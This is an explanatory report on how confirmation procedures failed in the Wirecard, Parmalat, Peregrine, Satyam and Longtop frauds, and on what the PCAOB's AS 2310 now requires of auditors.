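A second Singapore firm, Strategic Corporate Investments, also confirmed balances to Wirecard. Its sole director was Shanmugaratnam's brother Thilagaratnam, and its real owner was O'Sullivan. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, Thilagaratnam took $500 a month to be the director on paper and stay out of the business. After requests from Wirecard's auditors, Shanmugaratnam prepared seven letters on Strategic's behalf, and Thilagaratnam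 signed them without looking at the bank account.

That account had once held real money, because Wirecard paid Strategic €54,718,880.76 between December 2014 and September 2015. The money then went to various other parties. The largest balance in the seven letters was exactly the same sum. An auditor who traced the payments would have found genuine transfers, and the letters would have made it seem that the money was still there.

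Thilagaratnam admitted failing to use reasonable diligence, and in February 2024 a court sentenced him to four weeks in prison. He did not know what the letters were for or whether they were true, so he was not quite a complicit respondent. But someone who signs without checking is just as useful to a fraud, and he has no knowledge of the fraud to reveal if an auditor calls. His signature also added no information to his brother's, because the same man had written both firms' letters.

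### The 2018 audit

By the end of 2018 the escrow accounts supposedly held about €976 million, all at OCBC, a large Singapore bank. EY's emails show that some of its staff wanted better evidence. On 6 December 2018 EY asked whether Wirecard had taken any money out of the trustee accounts that year and, if not, why not. It also asked how it could check that the money was there, beyond a balance confirmation, and whether the trustee could produce bank statements.

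On 26 March 2019 the trustee, Shanmugaratnam, visited Wirecard's headquarters and showed EY what appeared to be OCBC statements. EY noted that the balances matched but received no copies. In a December email, EY mentioned having looked at similar papers during an earlier visit to Singapore. Because the trustee brought the statements himself, they were not independent confirmation from OCBC.

EY received Citadelle's confirmation for the year by email on 11 April 2019, but it was dated 12 April. Unlike earlier letters, it gave no account numbers. It did not name the bank, and the company stamp no longer had full stops.

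Another test shows how much EY relied on the trustee. That year it used new software to look for patterns in the Dubai subsidiary's bookkeeping, and its instructions required staff to trace at least ten payments to a source such as a bank statement. Staff could not do this because no payment referred to a particular invoice. EY recorded the test as complete without objections, citing the trustee's confirmation of the cash in place of the payments that were supposed to provide evidence about it.

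### The bank that EY did not ask

People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that EY did not check the balances directly with OCBC from 2016 to 2018 (*EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, The Irish Times). A senior auditor at another firm called independent confirmation of bank balances "day-one training at audit school". Another source said OCBC had no banking relationship with Wirecard, held no escrow account for the trustee, and had received no query from EY in those years.

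EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws legally required it to rely on information from the trustee, The Irish Times reported. This defence has some merit, because the supposed account holder was Citadelle and OCBC would have had good reason to refuse to discuss the account with Wirecard's auditor. Wirecard also had no right under its contract with the trustee to bank statements, bank confirmations or even proof that the accounts had been opened.

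But bank secrecy protects the customer, and a customer can normally waive it. EY could have asked Citadelle to sign an authorisation and then sent it to OCBC. If Citadelle had signed, the bank would presumably have replied that there was no such account. If Citadelle had refused, EY would have learned that the trustee would not let it verify the hundreds of millions supposedly held for its client. The lack of a contractual right to see a statement was also a warning, since few companies would hand over such sums without one. EY could have made its opinion conditional on a change to the contract.

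Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting at Würzburg, told the Financial Times that the auditor "needs to have full control over the delivery of account confirmation". Lenz is right, but EY could have controlled every letter to and from Citadelle and still received false answers. It had already made its mistake by choosing a confirming party that depended on Wirecard's side for business. OCBC was the only organisation in the chain that had its own record of the account and nothing to gain from the lie.

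### Making the money move

EY's question about withdrawals suggests another test. An auditor could ask the trustee to send part of the escrow money to an account that Wirecard held at an unrelated bank, then confirm with that bank that it arrived. A forger can write €976 million in a letter as easily as €9 million, but a transfer requires the actual money.

The amount would have to be large, because managers who control a company can probably find €10 million for a few days, possibly from the company itself. A demand for half the supposed balance would be much harder to meet. Real money did circulate around Wirecard, including the €23 million from an unknown payer and the €54.7 million that passed through Strategic. McKesson's managers had also sent real money in a circle through dummy firms. The auditor would also have to find out where the money came from, which EY did not do with the payment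 for PayEasy.

EY's files show only one payment in 2018 from any of the three partners, about €15 million from PayEasy, even though the claimed business was growing. PayEasy alone supposedly owed €278 million at the end of that year, including advances to merchants. Rödl & Partner thought the gap between sales and cash received could have alerted EY to possible fraud. EY could have checked for that gap in Wirecard's own records, without third-party confirmation.

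### Manila

Wirecard told its auditors that in late 2019 the money had moved from OCBC to two banks in the Philippines. The Financial Times had already published an article on the company's "suspect accounting practices" on 15 October, and a second audit firm, KPMG, later carried out a special audit.

Wirecard's management board also replaced its trustee, Citadelle, with a man named M. K. Tolentino in a resolution of 20 February 2020, according to a list of documents in the first addendum to the Wambach report. The same list includes a statement for an account at Bank of the Philippine Islands that begins on 9 December 2019, ten weeks before the resolution. An auditor had reason to ask about the gap, although the board may have recorded its decision late.

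EY now had two balance confirmations addressed to it, one in the name of Banco de Oro dated 16 March 2020 and one in the name of Bank of the Philippine Islands dated the next day. They looked like better evidence than EY had accepted in Singapore, where it relied on a trustee's word about balances at a bank, because they seemed to come from the banks themselves.

KPMG could not obtain original documents from the banks to prove that the deposits existed, but Wirecard could still blame delays or uncooperative partners for the missing evidence. KPMG's report, published in April 2020, also contained the first officially disclosed details of the Asian business.

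In June, however, the banks told EY that the documents it had seen were "spurious" and that the accounts did not exist. "Spurious" could describe papers made by an outsider or by somebody inside a bank. If an outsider made them, they were forged replies, like the Bank of America letter at Parmalat. If insiders did, the fraud had accomplices inside two honest banks, and an auditor could expose them only by asking someone else at each bank. Either way, the fraud ended as Parmalat's had, when banks checked their own records.

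On 16 June, EY wrote to Thomas Eichelmann, the chairman of Wirecard's supervisory board, about possible irregularities, and refused to certify the 2019 accounts. Wirecard then disclosed the shortfall and filed for insolvency.

### €1.9 billion and other totals

Published figures for the missing money differ partly because the claimed balance kept growing. The balance was about €150 million at the end of 2015, €976 million at the end of 2018 and €1.9 billion in June 2020. The Singapore case concerns the €1.1 billion in Shanmugaratnam's 13 letters.

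Some reports give 1.7 billion rather than €1.9 billion. In reports from Singapore, the figure may be in Singapore dollars. Alkhatib, for example, converts the €1.1 billion in the letters to S$1.7 billion, a sum unrelated to the Philippine balances. Currency cannot explain a figure of €1.7 billion, which is comparable with €1.9 billion only if both cover the same accounts on the same date.

### Courts and regulators

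The clearest legal findings concern the letters. After a 26-day trial, a Singapore judge convicted Shanmugaratnam of 13 counts of falsifying accounts and O'Sullivan of five counts of abetting him. On 6 January 2026, Shanmugaratnam received ten years in prison and O'Sullivan received six and a half. Both said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force.

Nobody disputed that Shanmugaratnam knew the letters were false when he prepared them. The dispute was over whether he meant to defraud anyone. He said he knew of no scheme by Marsalek, Bellenhaus or others to deceive Wirecard. The court found that he had intended to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and that he did it to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan and the two managers. O'Sullivan claimed somebody had hacked his email and Telegram accounts and sent the instructions in his name. Marsalek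 has not stood trial because he is a fugitive, and Interpol has issued a notice for him.

EY has said throughout that it was a victim. In June 2020 it blamed an "elaborate and sophisticated fraud" by parties in several countries and said that "even the most robust audit procedures" might miss one like it. It later said that its German auditors had worked professionally and in good faith, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Members of parliament who read the second addendum criticized the firm, and Lisa Paus, a Green, said it was hard to imagine that courts would not find gross negligence.

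Germany's audit regulator, APAS, also found fault with EY's work. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

EY's argument is strongest for the letters themselves, which came from the trustee it had written to, and much weaker for the audits as a whole. EY had the trustee's denial in writing, its own background check had linked him to Senjo, and it had questions about withdrawals from the accounts. Writing to OCBC required no special skill.

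The criminal trial in Munich is ongoing, with a verdict planned for 14 January 2027. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, is the main defendant. Bellenhaus, also a defendant, is the prosecution's chief witness. He has an obvious interest in cooperating, but the pasted stamps in EY's files independently support part of his account.

Braun says the Asian business was real and others diverted its proceeds. The judges have expressed doubts. The false confirmations do not settle the question, because one would expect an empty escrow account whether the money had been stolen or never earned. In both cases, the assertion that the cash existed was false.

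Other evidence counts against him. Wirecard's insolvency administrator concluded that the business probably did not exist. PayEasy's accounts for 2018 show revenue of €666 million and a wage bill of about €267,000. That year Wirecard agreed to buy payment software from Al Alam and Senjo for €6.5 million each. The two contracts contained identical technical descriptions, and one page of Al Alam's contract has Senjo's name in six places where Al Alam's should be.

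In Braun's favour, EY staff made test purchases on merchants' websites and then saw them in a partner's system. The main Wambach report accepted these purchases as proof of outside customers, but the second addendum has a section on irregularities in the evidence for the purchases. Even a flawless test purchase would show only that a website took a payment, not that the partners handled billions of euros a year or that any of the proceeds belonged to Wirecard.

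## Peregrine, Satyam and Longtop: other ways of falsifying the bank's answer

In the two largest cases, it is hard to trace how the false answers reached the auditors. Nobody has shown who posted the Parmalat request, and people in three countries were involved in Wirecard's escrow letters. Three other frauds are easier to trace. The owner of Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, passed off a post-office box as his bank's address. Managers at Satyam, an Indian software company, took charge of the auditors' requests and brought back forged replies. At Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company, employees of real bank branches apparently confirmed money that did not exist.

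### Peregrine: a post-office box in the bank's name

Russell Wasendorf Sr. owned and ran Peregrine, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. A futures broker holds its customers' money as security for their trades, and American law requires it to keep that money in a separate account. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, and the National Futures Association (NFA), which the industry runs itself, both checked that Peregrine did so. When Peregrine collapsed in July 2012, more than $215 million was missing. Over 24,000 customers lost most of what they had invested, according to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against Peregrine's bank.

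Unlike Parmalat's account at Bank of America, Peregrine's account existed, and only its reported balance was false. The company opened it in 1992 at Firstar, which later became part of U.S. Bank, and customers' cheques went into it. Between May 2005 and June 2012 the actual balance averaged about $15.7 million and never rose above about $54 million, but Wasendorf eventually reported more than $200 million.

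Russell Wasendorf Sr., Peregrine's chief executive, hid the true bank balance by controlling communication between the company and the bank. By his own account, he ordered Peregrine's staff to bring him the bank's statements unopened. He then made replacements with Photoshop and inkjet printers. He also told the bank to discuss the account only with him and his personal assistant. The CFTC alleged that U.S. Bank's computer system contained the note "no account balance confirmations authorized".

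For years the forged statements were enough. In a signed confession, quoted in Alberta Farmer Express' *Ego too big to fail, PFG founder admits 20-year fraud*, Wasendorf said that the forgeries had started "nearly 20 years ago" and that he opened the post-office box when auditors began contacting banks directly. He rented it in Firstar's name and later changed the name to U.S. Bank. He also printed the box's address on the forged statements, so an employee who looked up the bank's address in Peregrine's files would find it.

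Peregrine's auditor was Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, an accountant who practised alone. According to the CFTC (2013), she let the company's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and decide who should receive it. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she posted the request herself without checking the address. The request was diverted to a post office box, where Wasendorf collected it. He then forged a bank employee's signature and confirmed the false balance.

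Wasendorf deceived his employees too, so the accounting staff may well have been honest. If they were, asking them about the address would have helped little, because they would have checked it against the same forged statements.

The CFTC also found that Veraja-Snelling had failed to notice that Wasendorf alone controlled the account and the reporting on it. The agency permanently barred her from practising before it and made her give up her right to payment for the 2011 audit.

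### The true answer of May 2011

The NFA had a chance to catch the fraud fourteen months before it collapsed. The CFTC alleged that in May 2011 an employee at the Cedar Falls branch received a confirmation form from the NFA, even though the form gave Wasendorf's box as the branch's address. She confirmed a balance of $7.1 million on the form and returned it to the NFA. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy of the form. He made a false version with a balance of $218,650,550 and sent that to the NFA as well.

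If this is right, the NFA received two replies about one account that differed by more than $211 million. Wirecard's managers later dealt with their trustee's honest denial in much the same way.

The branch employee's job was to look after the bank's relationship with Wasendorf, a valued customer for over 30 years. The CFTC accused U.S. Bank of using Peregrine customers' money as security for loans and of letting him spend it on a private aeroplane, a restaurant and his divorce. She had also read a Peregrine financial statement from 2004 that listed $90.1 million in the account, far more than it ever held. According to the CFTC, she admitted that the figure was "high". Yet she gave the true balance when the NFA asked for it, so being too close to a customer does not always stop a bank from reporting its own records accurately.

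### How electronic confirmation exposed Wasendorf

Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* cites a source who said that the NFA used to mail its forms to U.S. Bank and that Wasendorf intercepted them. By the summer of 2012 the NFA had started using the electronic service Confirmation.com, according to slides that Fox (2012) prepared for the company that runs it.

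A paper confirmation form goes to the address on the envelope. An electronic service sends the request to a bank contact whose identity it has independently checked, and the answer comes back the same way. The company under audit still has to authorise the bank to reply, but it doesn't supply the address. Wasendorf's post office box and copies of the bank's stationery were useless against this system.

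During an NFA audit in July 2012, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money when it had about $5.1 million, as reported in Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. The difference matches the $215 million that customers lost. On 9 July, with the authorities close to discovering the fraud, Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a note admitting it. The CFTC (2012) announced its lawsuit against him the next day. After nearly twenty years of forgeries, his last false claim went undetected for nine days at most. He pleaded guilty, and in January 2013 a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

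*PFGBest regulator* (Saphir, 2012) reports that the NFA's chairman told Reuters new technology had "caught" the fraud. He had a reason to stress this, since Wasendorf had fooled his organisation for years, and Confirmation.com had a product to sell. But the timing supports their account, since Wasendorf had dealt with paper requests for years and gave up when the NFA changed the method. The improvement came mainly from the route the request took, though, because the bank had given the true balance on a paper form in 2011. A letter to the branch's street address might have worked as well, if the NFA had believed the reply.

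### Satyam: invented invoices and invented deposits

Satyam employed more than 50,000 people, and its shares also traded in New York. On 7 January 2009 its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, confessed that most of its cash did not exist. He put the invented balances at ₹50.4 billion (5,040 crore), or a little over $1 billion.

The fraud began with sales. According to the SEC, senior managers had employees create 6,603 false invoices between 2003 and September 2008, which added about $1.1 billion to reported revenue. The employees entered them through a "super user" login. This recorded the invoices in the accounts but hid them from the heads of Satyam's business units, who would have known their units had never done the work. India's securities regulator, SEBI, counted 7,561 false invoices, possibly because it started from an earlier date.

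Managers also forged bank statements to show customers paying these invoices. On paper, much of this cash then moved into fixed deposits and earned interest. By the end, the invented interest came to ₹376 crore.

SEBI's *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors* compares Satyam's books for 30 September 2008 with what the banks later reported. The amounts are in crores of rupees.

| Bank | Satyam's books | The bank's figure |
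|---|---|---|
| Bank of Baroda, New York (current account) | 1,782.60 | 50.72 |
| HSBC (fixed deposits) | 798.95 | 0 |
| ICICI Bank (fixed deposits) | 725.30 | 0 |
| HDFC Bank (fixed deposits) | 704.16 | 0 |
| Citibank (fixed deposits) | 613.32 | 1.32 |
| BNP Paribas (fixed deposits) | 476.64 | 8.64 |

The differences add up to ₹5,040.29 crore, almost exactly the sum in Raju's confession. At the two banks where Satyam did have fixed deposits, the overstatement is a whole number of crores (612 at Citibank and 468 at BNP Paribas). Somebody apparently added invented deposits in round figures to the genuine ones.

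### Confirmations that came through the company

Satyam's auditors were Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network (PW India). According to the PCAOB (2011), they planned to confirm the cash with the banks but let Satyam's managers send the requests and bring back the supposed replies. Handing over the requests left the managers free to forge the replies.

Satyam's biggest current account was at Bank of Baroda's New York branch. SEBI's investigators alleged that the auditors never wrote directly to the branch in 34 quarters, although they did write to banks where Satyam held little or nothing. The auditors had evidence of a confirmation from the branch for only 12 of those quarters. Each was a photocopy of an email that the branch had supposedly sent to Satyam's representative in New York, who forwarded it to Hyderabad.

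The auditors also checked Satyam's cash reconciliations against its books and monthly bank statements, and inspected the fixed deposit receipts. All of this material came from Satyam, as SEBI pointed out about the current account.

Satyam also received emailed statements from Bank of Baroda that showed the real balance, while the false monthly statements came by internal courier from the chairman's office. SEBI's investigators alleged that the auditors knew about the discrepancies between the two sets. SEBI's order found that the evidence did not establish this, but still faulted the auditors for not getting statements from the bank.

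### The replies that disagreed

Some banks did write to PW India directly. SEBI's investigators looked at the five banks with fixed deposits over the six quarters from June 2007 to September 2008 and counted 13 direct replies out of a possible 30. HSBC and BNP Paribas each replied in five quarters, and the other three banks replied once each. The investigators alleged that the direct replies gave the true deposit balances, but that the auditors ignored them and relied on letters that came through Satyam and matched its inflated books.

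PW India denied this. It said that the two sets covered different accounts, that it had asked several branches of each bank, and that it expected more than one reply. On this view, a direct letter that left out the large deposits was incomplete, and the letter from Satyam covered the missing deposits. PW India also said that Indian banks often failed to answer auditors, and that auditors were not responsible for detecting forgeries.

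The explanation is plausible for a bank that answers branch by branch, but there is evidence against it for BNP Paribas. One of the bank's branch managers testified that the bank had combined the details of all Satyam's accounts in a report to PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Rediff (2010). If he was right, Satyam could not have had another ₹468 crore at a different branch, because the report would have included it. He also said that the bank had not issued the other confirmation. The letterhead on the false documents included the email address of a chief executive who had left in 2002.

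The forged letters had other defects, according to SEBI's investigators. They carried the addresses of banks' head offices, although the auditors had written to branches. Satyam's books listed more than 20 deposits at each bank and the auditors had asked for details, but the letters gave only a total. One letter, supposedly from ICICI Bank, did not name the company whose balance it was confirming.

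None of these defects proves that a letter is forged. The contradiction between the two sets was more serious. PW India could have tested its explanation for it by asking each bank's head office to list every account Satyam held. The firm's audit manual warned that unless the auditor controlled the requests, a client might withhold confirmations or manipulate the replies.

### What the American regulators ordered

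On 5 April 2011 the SEC and the PCAOB announced settlements with five PW India firms. The SEC (2011) found that staff throughout PW India "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to clients and rarely questioned the answers. This was a habit across clients, so Satyam's managers could rely on it.

The five firms paid the SEC $6 million, and two of them paid the PCAOB another $1.5 million. They had to retrain staff, change their audit procedures and accept an independent monitor. The SEC settlement also barred them from taking on new American clients for six months, and the PCAOB extended the ban until the monitor found significant progress. They settled the PCAOB case without admitting or denying its findings. Satyam paid the SEC $10 million.

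The orders did not accuse PW India's firms of taking part in the fraud. In India, SEBI's investigators did allege complicity, which the firms denied, and prosecutors charged two of the partners who had led the audit. After the fraud came to light, the auditors acknowledged in a letter, reprinted by BCAJ, that they had "placed reliance on management controls over financial reporting", but the managers who ran those controls were committing the fraud.

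### Why Raju confessed

No bank or auditor exposed the fraud at Satyam. In December 2008 Raju tried to have the company buy controlling stakes in Maytas Properties and Maytas Infra, two property and infrastructure businesses that he and his brother controlled. He later called this a last attempt to replace Satyam's fictitious assets with real ones. Satyam's books would have shown the cash as spent on the businesses. The sellers would have known that the cash was missing and had no reason to complain.

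Investors complained because they believed the money was real and did not want it to go to the Raju family. Satyam's American shares fell from $12.55 to $5.70 in a day, and the company dropped the deal that evening. An independent director then forwarded the lead audit partner an email, apparently from a whistleblower, describing the false invoices and bank balances. SEBI's investigators alleged that the auditors did nothing about it. Raju confessed two weeks later.

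### Longtop: false answers from real branches

Longtop made software for Chinese financial companies. Deloitte's Chinese firm had approved Longtop's accounts for six years in a row, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011). Deloitte was more careful than Satyam's auditors because it got its confirmations directly from the banks, but "the confirmations were lies", according to a column carried by China Digital Times.

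During the audit for the year ended 31 March 2011, Deloitte decided to go back to some of the banks. It did not publicly explain why, but it had recently resigned as auditor of another Chinese company, China MediaExpress, partly over bank confirmations, and may have started to distrust them in general.

Going Concern reproduced Deloitte's resignation letter to the chairman of Longtop's audit committee. According to the letter, bank staff said that they had no record of certain transactions and that earlier confirmation replies were false. The deposit balances they reported also differed significantly from those in the earlier confirmations and in Longtop's books, which had agreed with each other.

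Deloitte began a second round of formal confirmations on 17 May, apparently writing to the banks' headquarters instead of the branches that had answered before. Within hours, Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it. RealClearMarkets also mentions threats to the auditors. Finextra's *Auditors exit and CFO quits as SEC probes Longtop* reports that Deloitte complained of "deliberate interference" in its audit and the "unlawful detention" of its files.

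The obstruction was itself strong evidence. If the branches had told the truth, headquarters would have repeated it, and Longtop would have had no reason to seize Deloitte's files to prevent a routine question. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, Deloitte disclosed that a top Longtop executive had admitted that the books were fraudulent. Deloitte resigned on 22 May, five days after the second round began.

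The evidence that branch employees lied is weaker than the evidence that the confirmations were false. Deloitte reported that bank staff had called the earlier replies false, but complicit branch employees could have signed them or someone from Longtop could have forged them. Deloitte's apparent switch to bank headquarters fits complicity better, because it would have had less reason to bypass the branches if it trusted their staff. The same uncertainty applies to the two Philippine bank letters at Wirecard.

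Longtop's shareholders sued Deloitte over its earlier audit opinions. In April 2013 Judge Shira Scheindlin dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Deloitte had made a false statement or had acted with the required intent. Her ruling was about the pleadings and did not establish that those audits were good.

### Five frauds compared

The periods in the table are approximate and do not all measure the same thing. Longtop's period is based on the annual reports that the company later told investors not to rely on, which are listed in Fox Business' *China's Longtop gets Wells notice from SEC*.

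| Case | Point of attack | What agreed with what | Time undetected | What broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parmalat | Forged reply in the name of a real bank | The subsidiary's ledger, its bank statements and the bank's supposed letter | About eight years for the fictitious assets, nine months for the letter | A second request that reached the bank |
| Wirecard | Complicit trustee, then false papers in the names of two banks | Wirecard's books, its partners' figures and the confirmations | About four years from the first false letter | The two banks checked their own records |
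| Peregrine | Request diverted to the owner's post-office box | Forged bank statements and forged confirmation forms | Nearly 20 years | Electronic requests that bypassed the box |
| Satyam | Forged replies, with managers controlling the requests | Invoices, books, bank statements, deposit receipts and confirmations | Seven or eight years | The chairman's confession after investors blocked a purchase |
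| Longtop | Branch staff, apparently complicit | The company's books and the branches' replies | At least three annual reports | Visits to the banks, then a new round of requests |

Four of the five frauds ended when somebody reached, or was about to reach, a bank's own records by a route the company did not control. The new evidence could look much like the old. At Parmalat, a fax from the real bank disproved a letter forged in its name. None of the five frauds ended because an auditor collected more evidence from the same sources. At Satyam, the fifth case, the auditors repeated their checks for 34 quarters, and each new set of forged documents agreed with the last.

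Satyam only partly fits this pattern. Raju did not control its shareholders, but they had no evidence that the cash was missing. After they blocked his attempt to hide the shortfall, he revealed it himself, and the banks' figures later confirmed what he had said.

Reaching an honest source was not always enough, either. A true answer arrived in the Peregrine and Wirecard cases, and probably in Satyam's, while the fraud continued. In each case, a false answer that matched the books also arrived. An auditor who treats agreement with the books as a sign of reliability will tend to choose the false answer when two replies conflict. The reply that disagreed with the books was better evidence in these cases, because nobody at the company had a reason to invent it.

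All five frauds were discovered, so they cannot show how often confirmations are false, or how often an ordinary confirmation stops a fraud while it is still small. They probably also make bank records look more reliable at exposing fraud than they are, since a fraud might never have come to light if it had also corrupted the bank's head office, or if its managers had replaced the fake assets with real ones in time. Raju came close to doing the latter. If investors had accepted the Maytas purchase, Satyam's books could have shown two real businesses in place of the invented deposits.

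## What reviews of audit failures found and what the rules now require

Five famous frauds are a poor guide to how confirmations usually fail, and the SEC's enforcement files cover many more cases. When the agency acts over a company's accounts or its audit, it describes what went wrong in an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release. *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process* (Janvrin, Caster and Elder, 2010) examines the releases that bear on confirmations.

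Janvrin and colleagues found frauds that auditors might have detected by confirming more items, such as large cash balances, marketable securities (shares and bonds the company could sell quickly) and the terms of major transactions. In some cases managers had asked the auditors not to confirm particular accounts, as McKesson's president did in the 1930s. In others the auditors did not check that the replies were genuine. The researchers also found several cases in which a company colluded with its suppliers, customers or related parties (people or firms with close ties to it).

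Auditors can deal with most of these problems themselves by refusing such requests from managers, confirming more accounts and checking where replies came from. Collusion is harder to deal with because an auditor may do all of this and still receive a false answer.

The finding that more confirmations might have exposed a fraud also relies on hindsight, because it assumes the managers would not have prepared for the extra request. Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner, opened his post-office box only when auditors began contacting banks directly, so wider use of confirmations can change how people commit fraud as well as how often they get caught.

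### Outsiders who sign, and outsiders who slip

Complicit respondents can be ordinary business partners. In its investigation of U.S. Foodservice, an American food distributor, the SEC charged individuals who had signed confirmations of nonexistent debts to the distributor, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Liability for False Vendor Confirmations* (2006). The agency promised to "hold accountable those who work to subvert" the confirmation procedure. It had earlier charged employers whose staff gave auditors false confirmations, and the blog refers to proceedings against Amazon.com and AIG.

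The threat of prosecution should discourage a sales manager at a large supplier, who has a career to lose and little to gain from a customer's fraud. It probably does less to discourage the owner of a small trustee firm who depends on the people asking for a false confirmation letter. Wirecard's trustee was sentenced to prison almost ten years after his first false letter.

A confirmation can also be true and still mislead the auditor. Suppose a customer confirms that it owes $2 million for machines, but a secret side agreement lets it return all of them. The debt exists on paper and the customer has answered honestly, but the company has not really made a sale. Such side agreements appear in the enforcement releases. An auditor who suspects one has to ask about the terms of the deal as well as the balance.

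Accounting researchers have found that confirmations can be good evidence that receivables exist, but many customers do not reply, and even honest customers who do reply sometimes overlook errors. They are more likely to overlook a bill that is too low than one that is too high, because they have more reason to complain about being overcharged. This should help auditors detect invented sales, which overstate what the customer owes.

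Carelessness of this kind explains little about the five frauds. The closest example is the Wirecard trustee's brother, who signed letters for a business he was paid to stay out of.

### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its latest survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to 43 per cent of the detections, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method, which implies that internal audits uncovered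 roughly 15 per cent.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also attributed 43 per cent of detections to tips. Customers supplied 21 per cent of those tips and vendors 11 per cent, so nearly a third came from the kinds of outsiders auditors write to when they confirm receivables and debts.

External auditors detect few of these frauds. According to The American Genius, they caught 3.0 per cent of cases in an older edition of the survey, while 7.0 per cent were found by accident.

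The 3 per cent does not measure how often audits fail, let alone how often confirmations do, because most of the surveyed frauds are much smaller than the ones at Parmalat or Wirecard. The median loss in the 2026 survey was $104,000, and a typical case lasted 12 months. An auditor looking for errors that would matter to investors in a large company may properly ignore amounts of that size. Many of the cases also involve theft by employees, so there may be no false bank balance to confirm.

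ACFE also reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls, such as audits of financial statements, suffer smaller losses and detect frauds sooner. Audits may be part of the reason, but organisations that pay for such controls probably differ from others in many ways.

People at both Wirecard and Satyam received tips before the frauds came out, but the tips did not resolve either case. The auditors could have used them as a reason to ask the banks directly. A tip is most useful when someone checks it against records that the accused managers do not control.

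### What caught frauds leave out

None of this research shows how often confirmations work, because a manager whose plan fails at the first honest reply may never appear in the enforcement files. Other managers may have dropped the idea because they expected the auditor to write to the bank. If regulators had described 100 frauds in which an auditor relied on a false confirmation, the procedure would have stopped one attempt in five if managers had made 125 attempts, but 99 in 100 if they had made 10,000. The enforcement files would look the same in both cases.

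The example also assumes that every successful fraud is eventually discovered. Undiscovered frauds would lower the procedure's true success rate, and frauds that confirmations deterred would raise it. Researchers can measure how often honest customers overlook an error by sending them requests with wrong figures, but they cannot easily run a similar experiment on people who have agreed to lie.

Enforcement cases are better evidence of how confirmations fail than of how often they fail. But they probably overstate the share of crude failures, because investigators can recognise a forged signature more easily than they can prove that a genuine respondent lied.

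### AS 2310

The PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, AS 2310, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It keeps the rule that the auditor selects the items, sends the requests and receives the replies. Blank forms remain optional. If the respondent sends the reply to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor should ask the respondent to resend it directly. If no direct reply arrives, the auditor has to treat the item as unanswered, even when the company can produce a signed letter.

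The rules also say that auditors should consider what they know about a respondent's motives, willingness to answer and ties to the company when deciding whom to ask. This information may suggest that the respondent has an incentive or is under pressure to give a false answer. If there is no suitable respondent, the auditor has to look for other evidence.

This requirement covers information of which the auditor "is aware", so it does not by itself oblige the auditor to investigate every respondent. A separate PCAOB standard requires auditors to learn about a company's related parties. That work should reveal some compromised respondents, but managers who invent a counterparty will try to hide their connection to it.

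Under AS 2310, the auditor should either confirm cash held by third parties or inspect the information directly in the records of a knowledgeable outside source. For receivables, the auditor may use less direct evidence if past experience suggests that customers will not answer confirmation requests, such as a customer's purchase order or a carrier's shipping document that the company has on file. The standard has no similar exception for cash.

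Reading the balance in a bank's own system is safer than asking an employee to certify it, because a corrupt branch manager can easily sign a false letter but would usually find it much harder to change the bank's ledger. The auditor still has to reach the real system. If the company supplies the web address or the login, it could direct the auditor to an imitation site, much as Wasendorf used a post-office box.

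When an auditor uses an electronic service to carry confirmation requests and replies, AS 2310 requires the auditor to understand the service's protections against interception and alteration, and to determine whether they are well designed and working. The auditor must also find out whether the audited company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service or has contractual rights over it. If it could, the auditor should not use the service.

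An auditor who cannot get a reliable reply performs alternative procedures. For a receivable, the auditor might check whether the customer later paid. The PCAOB notes that alternatives using outside information are generally better than those using only the company's records. The auditor may skip alternative procedures only if treating every unverified item as false would not change the audit's conclusion. The auditor should also consider whether the lack of a reliable reply makes fraud more likely. If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor must consider the effect on the audit opinion.

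### The five frauds under the new rule

All five frauds ended before AS 2310 took effect, and American standards did not govern every audit involved. The table is therefore a thought experiment, based on the assumptions that the auditor followed the standard in full and that the fraudsters did not change their methods in response.

| False evidence | Most relevant requirement | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
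| Parmalat's Bank of America letter | The auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly | Stopped, if the company had kept the original request |
| Wirecard's letters from its trustee | The auditor considers the respondent's ties to the company and the substance of the arrangement | Uncertain |
| Wirecard's letters in the names of two Philippine banks | The auditor obtains confirmation directly or views the banks' own records | Probably stopped, unless an accomplice inside the bank answered |
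| Peregrine's diverted requests | The auditor determines that the address is correct | Stopped, if the auditor looked up the address outside the company's files |
| Satyam's forged replies | The auditor sends the requests and receives the replies directly | Stopped |
| Longtop's replies from bank branches | The auditor chooses a knowledgeable and objective respondent | Probably accepted, if branch staff were complicit |

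The requirements that would have stopped the frauds at Peregrine and Satyam are not new in substance. The 2009 text of the international standard already called for auditors to test the addresses used for confirmation requests, and the manual used by Satyam's auditors included a warning about losing control of the requests. A clearer American rule helps only if auditors follow it more closely than they followed the older guidance.

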